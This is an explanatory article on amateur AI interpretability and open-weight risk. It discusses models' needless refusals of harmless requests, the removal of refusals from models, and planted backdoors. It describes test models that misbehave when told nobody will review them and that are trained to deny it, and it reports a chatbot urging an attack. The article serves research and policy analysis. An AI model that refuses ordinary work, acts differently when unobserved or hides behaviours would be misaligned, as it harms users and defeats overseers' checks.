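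TruthfulQA has 817 questions to which many people believe a false answer, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. With that many questions, the standard error of the difference in the second row is about 2.4 points if we treat the two runs as independent. The drop of 5.8 points is unlikely to be chance, and the original research on refusal found a similar drop. The change in general knowledge is small enough to be noise, so a maker who ran only MMLU would have concluded that the edit was harmless.

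The model's maker called it a "crude, proof-of-concept implementation", so a more careful edit might do less damage. The writer suspects that the edit made the model more agreeable and so more willing to endorse popular beliefs. Fafuła raises a similar possibility for the optimism about stocks. Neither tested it, but someone could by giving the original and edited versions the same harmless questions that include a mistaken opinion, then counting how often each version agrees.

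### Why people want them, and what worries others

The makers' reasons are partly political. The developer of one popular tool told NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what AI may say, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". The developer also fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power permanently. In this view, AI is a tool like a search engine, and some criminals will use any tool. The developer told Stokel-Walker that removing refusals "turns a model into an answering machine" and does nothing else, but Fafuła's results are evidence that it has other effects.

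Many users complain of needless refusals, as when a model won't explain how to "kill" a frozen program. The measured rate depends on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* found that recent models refused only 0.4% to 2.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, an older test, but 15.2% to 45.2% of those in FalseReject, a newer one designed to provoke such refusals. Ordinary users probably see fewer of these refusals than they used to, but people who work on sensitive subjects still have reason to complain. Some of the models tested were closed, so the rates may differ for the open models that hobbyists edit.

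Security workers have a use for models with their refusals removed. Security Boulevard's *What is an Uncensored Model and Why Do I Need It* (2025) says that guardrails make many models less useful for defending computer systems, though the article is promoting uncensored models. NCITE's Samuel Hunter told NPR that police may use edited models to simulate terrorist attacks. Researchers also need such models to study what refusal does inside a model, as in the introspection experiment.

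Hunter also worries that these models encourage people as well as inform them. NCITE reports that at a demonstration for the US Congress, a staff member got a chatbot to plan a terrorist attack and asked whether to carry it out. The chatbot replied, "Yes, you should." One conversation, with no unedited model for comparison, can't show how often such models encourage violence or whether the edit caused this reply.

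Nobody knows how most people use edited models, because the models run privately on users' own computers. 10a Labs looked for indirect evidence in 1,643 applications on the code-sharing site GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classed 25% as explicitly malicious and 75% as ambiguous. It classed none as clearly legitimate, not even general-purpose chatbots, so these figures can't show how much of the use is harmless.

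One of the researchers behind the original work on refusal told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

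## How a community can check its own findings

Fafuła threw away a whole run after noticing a faulty prompt file. A community can't rely on all its members to be that careful, so it needs routines that catch mistakes. Citizen-science projects have several people judge the same item and mix in items with known answers. Hobbyists who study AI models could do both, and some of the tools already exist.

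### How many announced findings are true

Suppose hobbyists test 1,000 hypotheses about open models, of which 100 are true. Their tests confirm 60% of the true hypotheses and wrongly confirm 20% of the false ones. They therefore announce 60 true findings and 180 false ones, so only a quarter of what they announce is true. Now suppose other people repeat each announced finding, using tests that are just as good and make independent errors, and the community keeps only the findings that pass:

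| Stage | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Findings announced | 60 | 180 | 25% |
| Left after one replication | 36 | 36 | 50% |
| Left after two replications | about 22 | about 7 | 75% |

Each pass multiplies the odds that a finding is true by the same number:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of true hypotheses that pass / share of false ones that pass)

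Here the multiplier is 0.6 / 0.2 = 3. The odds start at 1 to 9 and become 1 to 3 after the first test, 1 to 1 after one replication, and 3 to 1 after two.

A finding that fails one replication can still be true. The first round of replications rejects 144 false findings and 24 true ones, so about 14% of the rejected findings (24 of 168) are true.

Improving the first test can help more than repeating it. If negative controls cut the share of false hypotheses that pass from 20% to 5%, the hobbyists would announce 60 true findings and 45 false ones, so 57% would be true before any replication. One such control, rerunning the analysis on a small model with scrambled weights, is also easier to arrange than a replication, which needs a second person with time and interest.

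These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the rates for amateur interpretability. The share of tested hypotheses that are true probably also varies a lot. Someone who tests a published result on a new model is more likely to be right than someone who tries hundreds of patterns and follows up on the strangest ones.

### Errors that replicators share

The calculation holds only if the second person doesn't repeat the first person's mistakes. Suppose half of the 180 false findings come from an error that a popular AI coding assistant makes whenever anyone asks it for this kind of analysis. A second person who uses the same assistant will confirm all 90, along with 20% of the other 90 false findings (18) and 36 of the 60 true ones. True findings then make up 36 / (36 + 90 + 18) = 25% of the confirmed findings, the same share as before the replication.

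Several checkers can make the same mistake when they share a source of error. Many Snapshot Serengeti volunteers misread the same blurred photograph, and Kruger's five AI advisers all worked from the same evidence. A replicator can reduce this risk by writing new code from the description of the experiment instead of running the original notebook, and by using a different assistant. Testing the claim with a different method is better still. For example, a replicator could delete a supposed "refusal" pattern and see whether the model still refuses, instead of comparing activations again.

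### Testing people on models with known answers

A planted test is interpretability's version of a gold-standard item. An organiser mixes models that have a known hidden behaviour with clean models, gives a group the unlabelled set, and scores the group's reports. The scores estimate how often the group finds a real behaviour (the 60% in the calculation above) and how often it reports one that isn't there (the 20%). They can't estimate the calculation's other number, the share of hypotheses that are true, because that depends on what people choose to investigate.

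Suppose a group reports backdoors in 6 of 20 clean models. Its observed false-positive rate is 30%, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from about 12% to 54%. With 60 false reports on 200 clean models, the interval would be about 24% to 37%. A group that made no false reports on 20 clean models could still have an underlying false-positive rate as high as 17%.

A false-positive rate of 30% would make the group's alarms nearly useless wherever backdoors are rare. If 10 of 1,000 downloaded models had a backdoor and the group detected 80% of them, it would correctly flag 8 models and wrongly flag 297 of the 990 clean ones. Fewer than 3% of the flagged models would have a backdoor.

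The organiser has to decide in advance what counts as a hidden behaviour, because ordinary models have many behaviours that work like backdoors. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* gives the example of a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:", which makes a model answer in Spanish. This behaviour has a trigger and a response, but nobody planted it and it does no harm. A group that reported it as a backdoor would be raising a false alarm, even if it described the model correctly.

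The clean models also need some harmless further training. If the organiser used an untouched base model, entrants could identify it by subtracting the published weights and getting zero. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by training five pairs of small Qwen models. One model in each pair misbehaved when told in its instructions that nobody would review its answers, for instance by not mentioning an obvious danger. Its partner had similar training but always behaved properly.

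These pairs showed that a common way of questioning models can be misleading. Kane and colleagues tried ten tricks on all ten models, such as starting the model's reply with a fake bug report that described the behaviour and letting the model continue. They collected 100 replies per trick from each model, and an AI judge decided whether a neutral auditor would conclude that the model had the behaviour. The judge decided this about as often for the clean models as for the others. Someone who tried the same tricks on a suspect model, without a clean partner for comparison, could easily mistake the replies for evidence of the behaviour.

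Kane and colleagues had more success with a method that trains the model a little further. They showed a model blatant examples of the suspected behaviour but let training change only a small, randomly chosen share of the trainable weights. A model that already had the behaviour picked it up faster. They measured this by comparing the result with ordinary training:

recovered share = behaviour score with few weights trained / behaviour score with all of them trained

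The recovered share is the score with 5% of the weights trained divided by the score with all of them trained, so scores of 32 and 50 give a share of 0.64. A real Qwen model claimed to have run code that it hadn't run, and the share for this behaviour was 0.64. The share was 0 for two control behaviours, lashing out at the user and recommending hard drugs. An earlier search through huge numbers of prompts had found the false claims about running code in this model, but neither control behaviour.

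A hobbyist could use this method without knowing a backdoor's trigger, but would still need to guess the hidden behaviour. Kane and colleagues knew which models had which behaviours, and they say they haven't compared the method with others in a realistic audit.

### Public sets of planted models

The largest public set is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It contains 56 altered copies of the 70-billion-weight Llama 3.3, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting a behaviour and two ways of training the model not to admit it when asked. The behaviours include flattering users, inventing citations and quietly favouring Russian interests. The team planted each behaviour by training some models on conversations in which an assistant behaved that way, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described the behaviour.

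The set also includes smaller versions based on the 14-billion-weight Qwen 3. These take 28 gigabytes, so most home graphics cards can run them only in compressed form.

Sheshadri and colleagues used the models to compare tools. An AI investigator based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. With an ordinary chat window, at least one guess was right in 35.5% of runs. Adding a program that wrote many varied openings for the model to continue as plain text helped most, raising success to 58.0%. Tools for looking inside the model helped less, and the two that amateurs are most likely to know, the logit lens and sparse autoencoders, provided little benefit on any type of model. Steering the model towards honesty by changing its activations lowered success to 22.3%.

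Ten guesses per model are too many for testing a community, because someone who had read the public list of 14 behaviours could name any ten and be right 71% of the time without examining the model. An organiser using these models would do better to accept one answer per model and allow "nothing" as an answer. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, so the organiser would also need to add clean models without one. The team has published its training data, and half of the conversations it used to plant behaviours were ordinary chats, so further training on those alone should give a reasonable clean version.

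The models with planted behaviours need checking too. Kane and colleagues tested 13 of the Qwen versions against standards they had registered in advance. A model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and its rate had to exceed the unaltered Qwen's by clearly more than 20 percentage points. Only seven passed, and the six that failed included the models for flattery, self-promotion and favouring Russia. The prompts or the AI judge may have been partly responsible, and Sheshadri and colleagues had found that all the Llama versions showed their behaviours more than the original Llama did. But an organiser who used the Qwen versions without checking them could mark a careful group wrong for missing a behaviour that hardly ever appeared.

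The Anti-BAD Challenge, part of the 2026 SaTML conference, asked entrants to repair backdoored language models without harming their normal performance, often with little information about the triggers. SynthSAEBench tests methods that look for features by providing artificial activations whose true features are all known.

### A contest with a sealed answer

Jane Street's entrants had to trust the firm not to change the answers before announcing them. In a July 2026 contest, Vulcora, which develops tools for detecting backdoors, removed the need for that trust. It published seven altered copies of SmolLM2-135M-Instruct, which is small enough to run on almost any computer. One was a teaching model with a published trigger, five were decoys, and one had a secret trigger. The prize for finding the secret trigger doubled every day until it reached $51,200.

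Before the launch, Vulcora published a hash of the answer. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly work backwards from the code or find a second text that produces it. According to Vulcora's *protora-mbd-challenge-6*, the hashed text contained the identity of the backdoored model, its trigger and response, and the fingerprints of all seven model files. It also included a random 256-bit number, which prevented entrants from finding the answer by hashing likely answers until a code matched. Once the company revealed the text, anyone could recompute the hash and confirm that neither the answer nor the models had changed.

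Entrants could also tell at once whether they were right, because the model produced a fixed sentence only when given the exact trigger. The trigger in Jane Street's warm-up model did not have to be exact.

After the contest, Vulcora announced in its headline that the backdoored model had been the "*least* suspicious" of the seven, without mentioning a winner. The company had run published backdoor scanners on the models before the contest. *A public $51.2K backdoor-recovery challenge* reports that all the scanners designed for language models missed the backdoor, and that a couple ranked a clean model as more suspicious.

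One reader, replying to ArianVR in *Backdoor Challenge Announcement*, argued that a scanner which ranks a clean model above the backdoored one is worse than no scanner, because its results run opposite to the truth. Seven models are too few to show that. A scanner that ranked them at random would put at least one other model above the backdoored one six times in seven, and would rank the backdoored one last one time in seven. The results therefore suggest that the scanners were useless on this backdoor rather than misleading. The same reader made a better point in asking Vulcora to publish every scanner's score for all seven models, since other people could reuse those scores after the trigger became public.

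The backdoor was also unusual. Vulcora describes it as an exact circuit that stops working when the weights are stored at lower precision, and says it lacks the statistical traces that training normally leaves. A scanner could miss it and still catch ordinary trained backdoors. Vulcora also has a commercial interest in showing that other people's scanners fail. A more informative contest would include several kinds of backdoor and many more clean models, and would ask entrants for a verdict on each model.

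### Repeating a laboratory's paper on open models

Planted tests measure how reliable people and methods are, but a community also has to check particular claims. Zach Goldfine built a tool to make this easier while he was learning interpretability from the ARENA training course. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes it as a harness for replicating interpretability papers, which is software that runs the experiments and reports the results in a standard form. The tool works on a MacBook. The user asks an AI coding agent to replicate a named paper on a named model, and the agent runs the experiments and submits the results to a shared public collection.

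Goldfine first used the harness on an Anthropic paper, *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026). The paper reported patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that represented emotions such as fear or joy. The patterns appeared in fitting contexts and predicted the model's preferences, and adding them to its activations changed its behaviour. Goldfine repeated the work on six Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with one to nine billion weights.

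Goldfine called the result a draft, published a review alongside it, and invited criticism. Neuronpedia's team still wanted the harness to produce code that others could rerun, and wanted to compare its replications with ones people did by hand. That comparison matters because an agent that can make a mistake in an experiment can miss the same mistake when reviewing it. One could also run the harness on a model with scrambled weights and see whether it still reported success.

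Checking a finding on six models from three families also amounts to fewer than six independent tests, because models in the same family usually share much of their training data and design.

*Reproduction Report (Part 1)* (Hong, 2026) gives a clearer account of which findings replicated. Hong, a researcher at Massachusetts General Hospital and Harvard Medical School, repeated the first part of the study on Llama 3.1 8B with 171 emotions. The main findings held. Hong found a pattern for each emotion, and the patterns detected emotions that a text implied without naming. They also responded to changes in the numbers in a text, and their strength correlated with the model's preferences. But adding a pattern to the activations had one effect that was the opposite of what the original study found.

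As Hong points out in *Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I*, Anthropic hadn't released its code and had studied only a closed-weight model. Anyone who wanted to repeat the work had to write their own code. That makes agreement more convincing, since a bug in Anthropic's code couldn't spread to the replications, but it makes disagreement harder to explain. The reversed effect could be a real difference between Claude and Llama, or it could come from a detail Anthropic's paper didn't describe.

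Replicators who write their own code can still copy a flaw in a study's design. *Gemotions*, a replication on the 31-billion-weight Gemma 4, followed Anthropic's procedure at full scale and generated 171,000 stories, ten for each combination of 171 emotions and 100 topics. If stories about grief share certain words, such as "funeral", a pattern found for grief could respond to those words instead of the emotion. Every replication that generated its stories the same way would then find the same pattern and seem to confirm the result. A different test would use stories that convey an emotion through events alone, without the telltale words.

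Failures to replicate a closed model's result are even harder to interpret. Lindsey reported that two versions of Claude Opus could detect a concept planted in their activations on about 20% of trials under the best settings. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama-3.1-405B* reports a failed attempt to reproduce this on a much larger open model than most amateurs use, run on eight rented processors. The writer chose Llama because it was the closest open match for Opus in size and type of training, but it is still a different model. The ability may be specific to Claude, or Llama may have it without showing it, since removing refusals from other open models made them much better at the same task. Only someone with access to Claude's weights can check the original experiment directly.

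### Corrections and a public record

A community also has to find errors after publication. In 2025 OpenAI ran a contest on the data-science site Kaggle to find unreported flaws in its open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. One entrant, Nils Durner, won an honourable mention for work that included ways to get around the model's refusals. Durner later announced a correction in *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge*, because a chart in the entry had used the wrong baseline and so reversed the direction of an effect.

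Suppose, for example, that a model answers 30% of forbidden requests under normal conditions and 20% with a new kind of prompt, so the prompt makes it more cautious. If the chart compares the 20% with a different condition in which the model answered only 10%, the prompt seems to make it less cautious. Repeating the experiment with that baseline would give the same wrong answer.

The judges apparently hadn't noticed the mistake, since the entry had already won its award. Durner planned to publish the exact prompts, random seeds and code with the corrected report, which would let readers check the new baseline. Durner also found that the results varied widely between the companies that hosted the model and between individual runs, so anyone who repeats such an experiment needs to record which service ran the model as well as the model's name.

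Corrections are useful only if people who read the original claim can find them. Kruger posted a correction in the same thread as the claim, but findings about AI models are usually scattered across forums, code repositories and personal blogs. Neuronpedia's Interpretability Explorer, launched in April 2026, is a public index that groups tools, papers and replications by topic. Anyone can add an entry, and Neuronpedia plans to include the replications from Goldfine's harness. If people also recorded their failed attempts there, readers could see whether a finding had passed two tests out of two or two out of twenty.

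Few people have much reason to publish a failure. According to its web page, OpenInterp, one person's project to build interpretability tools, published one of its own results that had failed replication. It also planned a permanent archive of fingerprinted results for late 2026, though the page mostly advertises features that didn't exist yet.

Professional researchers also have no standard way to audit experiments, according to *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), which points to two papers that reached conflicting conclusions. The paper proposes continuous public review, in which people keep adding replications and negative results to a finding after publication. A hobbyist community could adopt this more easily than a journal could, because the community doesn't have to end a review at a set point.

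### What AI help changes

AI has made each step of producing a finding cheaper. Lin, Chanin and Hanna write that starting an interpretability project often takes "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". In the earlier calculation, ten times as many tests would produce 2,400 announced findings instead of 240. If the community could still replicate only 100 of them, the share it checked would fall from 42% to 4%. People may also try less likely ideas when tests are cheap. If 2% of the hypotheses were true instead of 10%, only 6% of the announced findings would be true.

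AI can do some of the checking too. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) presents an AI agent that reviews interpretability papers by running their code instead of only reading their text. The agent found 51 problems that human reviewers had missed. Durner, who doesn't consider statistics a strength, asked GPT-5 to suggest methods and dropped several findings that had looked significant but weren't. This was a good use of an assistant because the advice led to fewer claims, and a statistician can verify the advice.

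Interpreting evidence can be harder for an AI agent than collecting it. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools that produced accurate clues about a hidden behaviour didn't help their AI investigator identify it. The investigator sometimes used the tool too little, failed to distinguish useful evidence from noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger model than Claude Haiku 4.5 might do better.

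An amateur who asks an assistant whether a striking result is a discovery or just noise may run into the same problems. If so, the effort needed to produce findings will fall faster than the effort needed to judge them.

Planted tests could turn part of this judging into a scored task. An agent that examined models with and without hidden behaviours could learn which of its methods raised false alarms. Chanin has similarly had Claude improve sparse autoencoders by testing them against SynthSAEBench. But the agent might also learn quirks specific to the planted models. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned their tools on 12 of the 56 AuditBench models, so those tools may do somewhat better there than on unfamiliar ones. An organiser would need to keep some models private and replace them regularly, because once the answers are online, later assistants may be trained on them.

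## Weighing research value against misuse

Planted tests and replications can show whether a finding is right, but not whether publishing it does more good than harm. Experts on open-weight models usually approach that question through marginal risk, the harm a release adds to what people could already do by other means. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reports that there is now high-level consensus that the risks of openness should be judged this way.

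### How to measure added harm

The definition is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Suppose 1,000 people want to write convincing scam emails, and 400 of them can already do so with existing tools. If a hobbyist releases an edited model and the number rises to 410, the release has added 10 capable scammers. That figure depends on the baseline. If only 100 of these people could have written such emails before chatbots existed, measuring from that period gives an increase of 310.

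Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into six steps. The analyst names the threat and who would carry it out, estimates how much of the harm happens without open models, and lists the existing defences. The analyst then presents the evidence that open models make things worse, assesses how easily defenders could adapt, and states the assumptions. The team checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

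Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to two threats. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the team knew of no evidence that criminals had used open models successfully. They judged the marginal risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people could adapt open image models to depict a particular person, and anyone could then use the result on an ordinary laptop.

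The test doesn't weigh harm against benefits, and it can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. It can also make a long series of releases look safer than it is. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that small increases in risk can compound even when each release looks acceptable. If 20 releases each raise expected harm by 2% over the one before, expected harm ends up 49% higher than it started (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49).

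### Four kinds of amateur work

Amateur projects differ a great deal in what they offer a misuser:

| Work | What a misuser gains | Skill the misuser still needs | What other people learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a feature | Usually nothing | High | What a pattern seems to represent |
| Finding a backdoor | The trigger, if people still use the model | Low | That the model is unsafe, and that the search method can work |
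| Publishing a general method for removing refusals | A way to alter many models | Moderate | How models produce refusals |
| Releasing a model without refusals | A working model | Very low | Little, if the method is already known |

Knowing which neuron promotes the word "an" doesn't help anyone write malware. Explaining a model's safety mechanisms is riskier, because the tools for removing refusals grew out of such research.

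Finding a backdoor's trigger usually reduces risk, because whoever planted the backdoor already knows the trigger and the users don't. But publishing it also tells everyone else how to activate the backdoor. The maker of a closed model can fix every copy at once, but Tse and colleagues point out that a fix for an open model works only where people choose to install it.

A general method may work on models that don't exist yet, so it has the widest reach of the four. We can also learn the most from it, because other people can test it on new models, measure its side effects and look for defences. Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and groups with resources like those of an AI company. A written method mainly helps the skilled developers. Once somebody packages it as a one-command tool, it helps people with much less skill.

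Ordinary users can run a published model whose refusal behavior has already been edited. Others learn little from each new release, because another edit mostly repeats what the first ones showed about refusal when dozens already exist. A researcher who needs an edited model for an experiment can usually make one without publishing it.

Removing refusals from an old model for the seventieth time also adds little marginal harm, because thousands of alternatives are already available. The risk is greatest when someone removes refusals from a model that is more capable than any earlier model without them.

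### Evidence of criminal use

The most detailed evidence of misuse comes from a 2025 study by Lin and colleagues, who gathered 17,104 models from Hugging Face, mostly by searching for terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW" (not safe for work). They trained a program that follows the links between models on 2,436 labelled examples, half of them uncensored, and it identified 11,598 models as uncensored. They then tested 84 of these on 55 harmful prompts. On average, the models answered 69% of the prompts without a recognised refusal phrase, compared with 23% for a group of 22 models with safeguards.

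The total is a poor measure of how many models amateurs have stripped of their refusals. About three-quarters (8,647) were compressed copies, and the team traced only 548 directly to abliteration. Some had never been trained to refuse, including four of the ten most popular models, which were early models from EleutherAI, the former volunteer group. Those ten accounted for nearly half of all downloads.

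The team then looked for services built on these models:

| Where the team looked | What it found | What the services or listings offered |
|---|---|---|
| Web applications advertised as uncensored | 52 that used an uncensored open model | Erotic role-play (37), uncensored chat (15), hacking or malicious code (10), erotic stories (8) |
| GitHub | 229 applications | Mostly benign uses; 14 classed as malicious, of which 11 were for erotic role-play and 3 for erotic stories |
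| Three underground forums | 32 listings naming 61 models | Mainly erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking |

Some web applications offered more than one service. The researchers used settings pages, online discussions and network traffic to try to identify the models behind 188 candidates. They succeeded for only 65, so the real number of services may be higher than 52.

"Malicious" is a broad label, because it includes erotic role-play and storytelling, much of which may be legal. But journalists had reported prompts describing child sexual abuse on one role-play service, Muah.AI, which had more than 14,000 active users. The ten hacking services are also hard to judge as a group. One, WhiteRabbitNeo, was advertised as a "cybersecurity co-pilot", and people who defend computer systems could use it too.

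How much misuse a study finds on GitHub depends heavily on how it defines misuse. Lin and colleagues classed 14 of 229 applications (6%) as malicious and described most of the others as benign, but 10a Labs classed none of its GitHub sample as clearly legitimate.

The study shows that people built and advertised these services, but it doesn't measure the resulting harm, such as victims, financial losses or successful attacks. A forum post promoting a criminal chatbot is evidence only of what the seller claims it can do. The study also can't show what users would have done otherwise. About 71% of the 52 web services also offered closed models or ones with safeguards, so a harmful conversation there might not have involved an uncensored model. In terms of the six steps, Lin and colleagues identified the threat in detail but didn't estimate the marginal risk.

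That doesn't mean the harm is small, because private use leaves no record.

### The case for openness

Open weights allow outsiders to test a model without its maker's permission. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) examined two versions of a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. One ran on Moonshot's servers behind the company's filter, and the other ran on another company's servers without it. Nobody outside the developer could make this comparison with a closed model. Such comparisons also need controls. In this audit, step-by-step reasoning was switched on in the first version and off in the second, so a difference between them could come from either the filter or the reasoning setting.

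Closed access rules out some research. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of a team that wanted to simulate online behavior, including toxic comments. Most closed models would have suppressed those comments.

Defenders also benefit from learning how weak refusals are. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, government evaluators found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting offensive hacking. Tse and colleagues add that further training on harmless data can accidentally damage a model's safeguards. A company that builds a product on an open model needs to know this before relying on refusals to protect its customers.

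Developers don't always report such tests themselves. For *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026), Casper, O'Brien and colleagues read the documentation for ten of the most popular language model families released in 2025. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss came with a report on what happened when someone deliberately trained the model to misbehave.

Removing refusals probably adds little risk from professional criminals, who have other ways around such a weak barrier. It adds more risk from people who would give up after the first refusal, because a ready-made model with refusals removed helps them most.

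### The case for restraint

Once an open model is released, nobody can recall it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases from 2025. After an update made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than three million downloads a month. Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3 either, and a hobbyist can't recall an edited model they regret releasing.

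The other argument is that the same edit becomes more dangerous as models improve. Kapoor and colleagues based their low estimate for software flaws on what models could do in early 2024. The US standards agency NIST has since evaluated Kimi K3 on 41 tasks on exploiting software flaws. TechInformed reports that it scored 32% and never reached the most serious outcome, running code of its choice on the target. The most capable models in the comparison reached that outcome on an average of 20 tasks.

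Its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is much better at hacking. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new model solved 81% of tasks on a different test, which Moonshot designed, while Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. Removing a model's refusals makes it more likely to help, and K3.1 Pro could then do far more than K3.

A model's size limits who can take advantage of this. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) puts K3.1 Pro in the class of models with three trillion weights. That many weights would fill about 6,000 gigabytes, or 375 times the memory of a 16-gigabyte home graphics card, and even a compressed copy is too large for most hobbyists to run. A group that can afford the hardware could still offer an edited version to others as an online service.

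### What hosting platforms can do

Hugging Face relies on users to report models that break its content policy. Lin and colleagues found that only 1,916 of the 11,598 uncensored models they studied (16.5%) carried the site's "Not-For-All-Audiences" label. They want platforms to look for such models themselves instead of waiting for reports.

An automatic search for uncensored models would produce many false alarms. The program built by Lin and colleagues was about 98.85% accurate on its labelled models, half of which were uncensored. If it made errors at the same rate on a site with 700,000 models, 11,598 of them uncensored, it would correctly flag about 11,500 and wrongly flag about 7,900, so roughly 40% of the flagged models would be mistakes. During testing, it misclassified one of Meta's safety-trained models because the description warned about the risks of its output. A platform that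 acted on such results automatically could punish people for documenting their models' risks honestly.

Taking a model down doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. The team found 3,826 of the uncensored models on at least one of five other hosting sites. Licences don't prevent misuse either, since 25 of the 52 web applications used models whose terms restricted commercial use.

Platforms still have some influence over casual users. They could remove a model from search results or ask people to identify themselves before downloading it, which would make it harder to get on impulse. A ban on all edited models would also affect researchers, so a platform could let them apply for access.

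### Disclosing methods in stages

Security researchers often privately report a software flaw to its maker and publish the details after a fix. Some AI developers now release models in a similar way. Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework by Tse and colleagues, first gave GLM-5.3 to approved security partners, then offered it through an online service, and finally published the weights.

Staged disclosure works well for backdoors. Someone who finds a trigger can tell the developer and the hosting site first, so that they can warn users or remove the files before the trigger is widely known. Staged disclosure works less well for a method of removing refusals, because nobody can repair the models that people have already downloaded. Delaying publication only gives developers time to prepare their next model.

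Withholding a method also makes the finding harder to check. Amateurs can partly avoid this by publishing their evidence, such as refusal rates, controls and side effects, but sharing the dangerous edited weights only with a few people who agree to repeat the tests. Lin and colleagues took a similar approach. They proposed no new way to make uncensored models, and they told six hosting sites what they had found. Two of the sites promised improvements.

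Amateurs have no institution to help them make these decisions, whereas Lin and colleagues submitted their plans to a university ethics board. A forum could partly make up for this by naming a few experienced members to read risky posts before publication.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

Platform rules and disclosure norms depend on people's cooperation. Another approach is to make models less useful to misusers once the refusals are removed. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can't help with it, even if it agrees to.

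In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this with knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. For some of them, a program first removed documents that contained at least two terms from a list. The strictest version removed about 8% of the main training data. A less strict version used a second program to check the flagged documents from the data for the final stage of training and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

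The team measured the results with public exam questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. It first discarded many of them, because a program that always chose the longest answer would have scored 46% on the four-option test. On a harder version, in which the models couldn't see the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. On unrelated subjects, they performed about as well as the unfiltered model.

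The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on relevant text. The filtering remained effective for up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after the original training had withstood. Training on ordinary encyclopaedia text also quickly weakened those added safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

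O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 training steps many, since anyone who can run 100 can probably run more. They think suitable training text may be the real obstacle, because the collection they used and its exam questions together cost more than $200,000 to create. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, consider it unclear whether needing such text would hinder a misuser.

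Filtering has other weaknesses. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a model that can search the web may find the information that filtering removed. None of the defences withstood an attack that combined extra training with such passages. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could often do the same search without a model, which would limit the risk the model adds. Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for attitudes. In other studies, removing toxic text from the training data didn't reliably stop models from producing it.

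Moonshot tried something similar with hacking skills on a much larger model. It removed material related to cyberattacks from K3.1 Pro's training before the open release, and also tested a version trained without those cuts. Constantin gives these scores from Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
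| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but reduced the improvement over K3 by only about a sixth, from 57.2 points to 47.7.

The result looks better when judged by what the release adds to the capabilities of freely available models. Moonshot wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what those models could do, and its released model scored below DeepSeek's on this test. Without the cuts, Moonshot's model would have scored 4.8 points above DeepSeek's. This comparison depends on what other companies have already released, so it would look different if DeepSeek had held its model back.

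Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot therefore probably left the hacking material out of that later stage, whereas O'Brien and colleagues filtered from the beginning. If so, the base model still contains whatever it learned about hacking. The published scores don't show how much further training would restore the missing skill.

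### Problems that remain unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models, and several affect these responses. One is how to filter out a dangerous skill that is closely tied to a useful one. Repairing a software flaw takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it, so removing that knowledge could also hurt defenders. Filtering doesn't always work even when the subject is easier to separate. One attempt with gpt-oss was ineffective, and developers publish too little about their methods for outsiders to tell why.

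Methods for making a finished model resist tampering are less developed. Their inventors often report that a model withstood training on thousands of harmful examples, but when other researchers tested such methods, the best withstood only several hundred training steps.

Platforms also lack a practical way to examine thousands of models or trace where each one came from. Developers can hide an identifying mark in a model's output, but common changes such as compression, merging and further training can make the mark undetectable. Comparing the weights of two models can show whether they are related, but covering a whole site would take millions of comparisons. Casper and colleagues also say it is still unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones.

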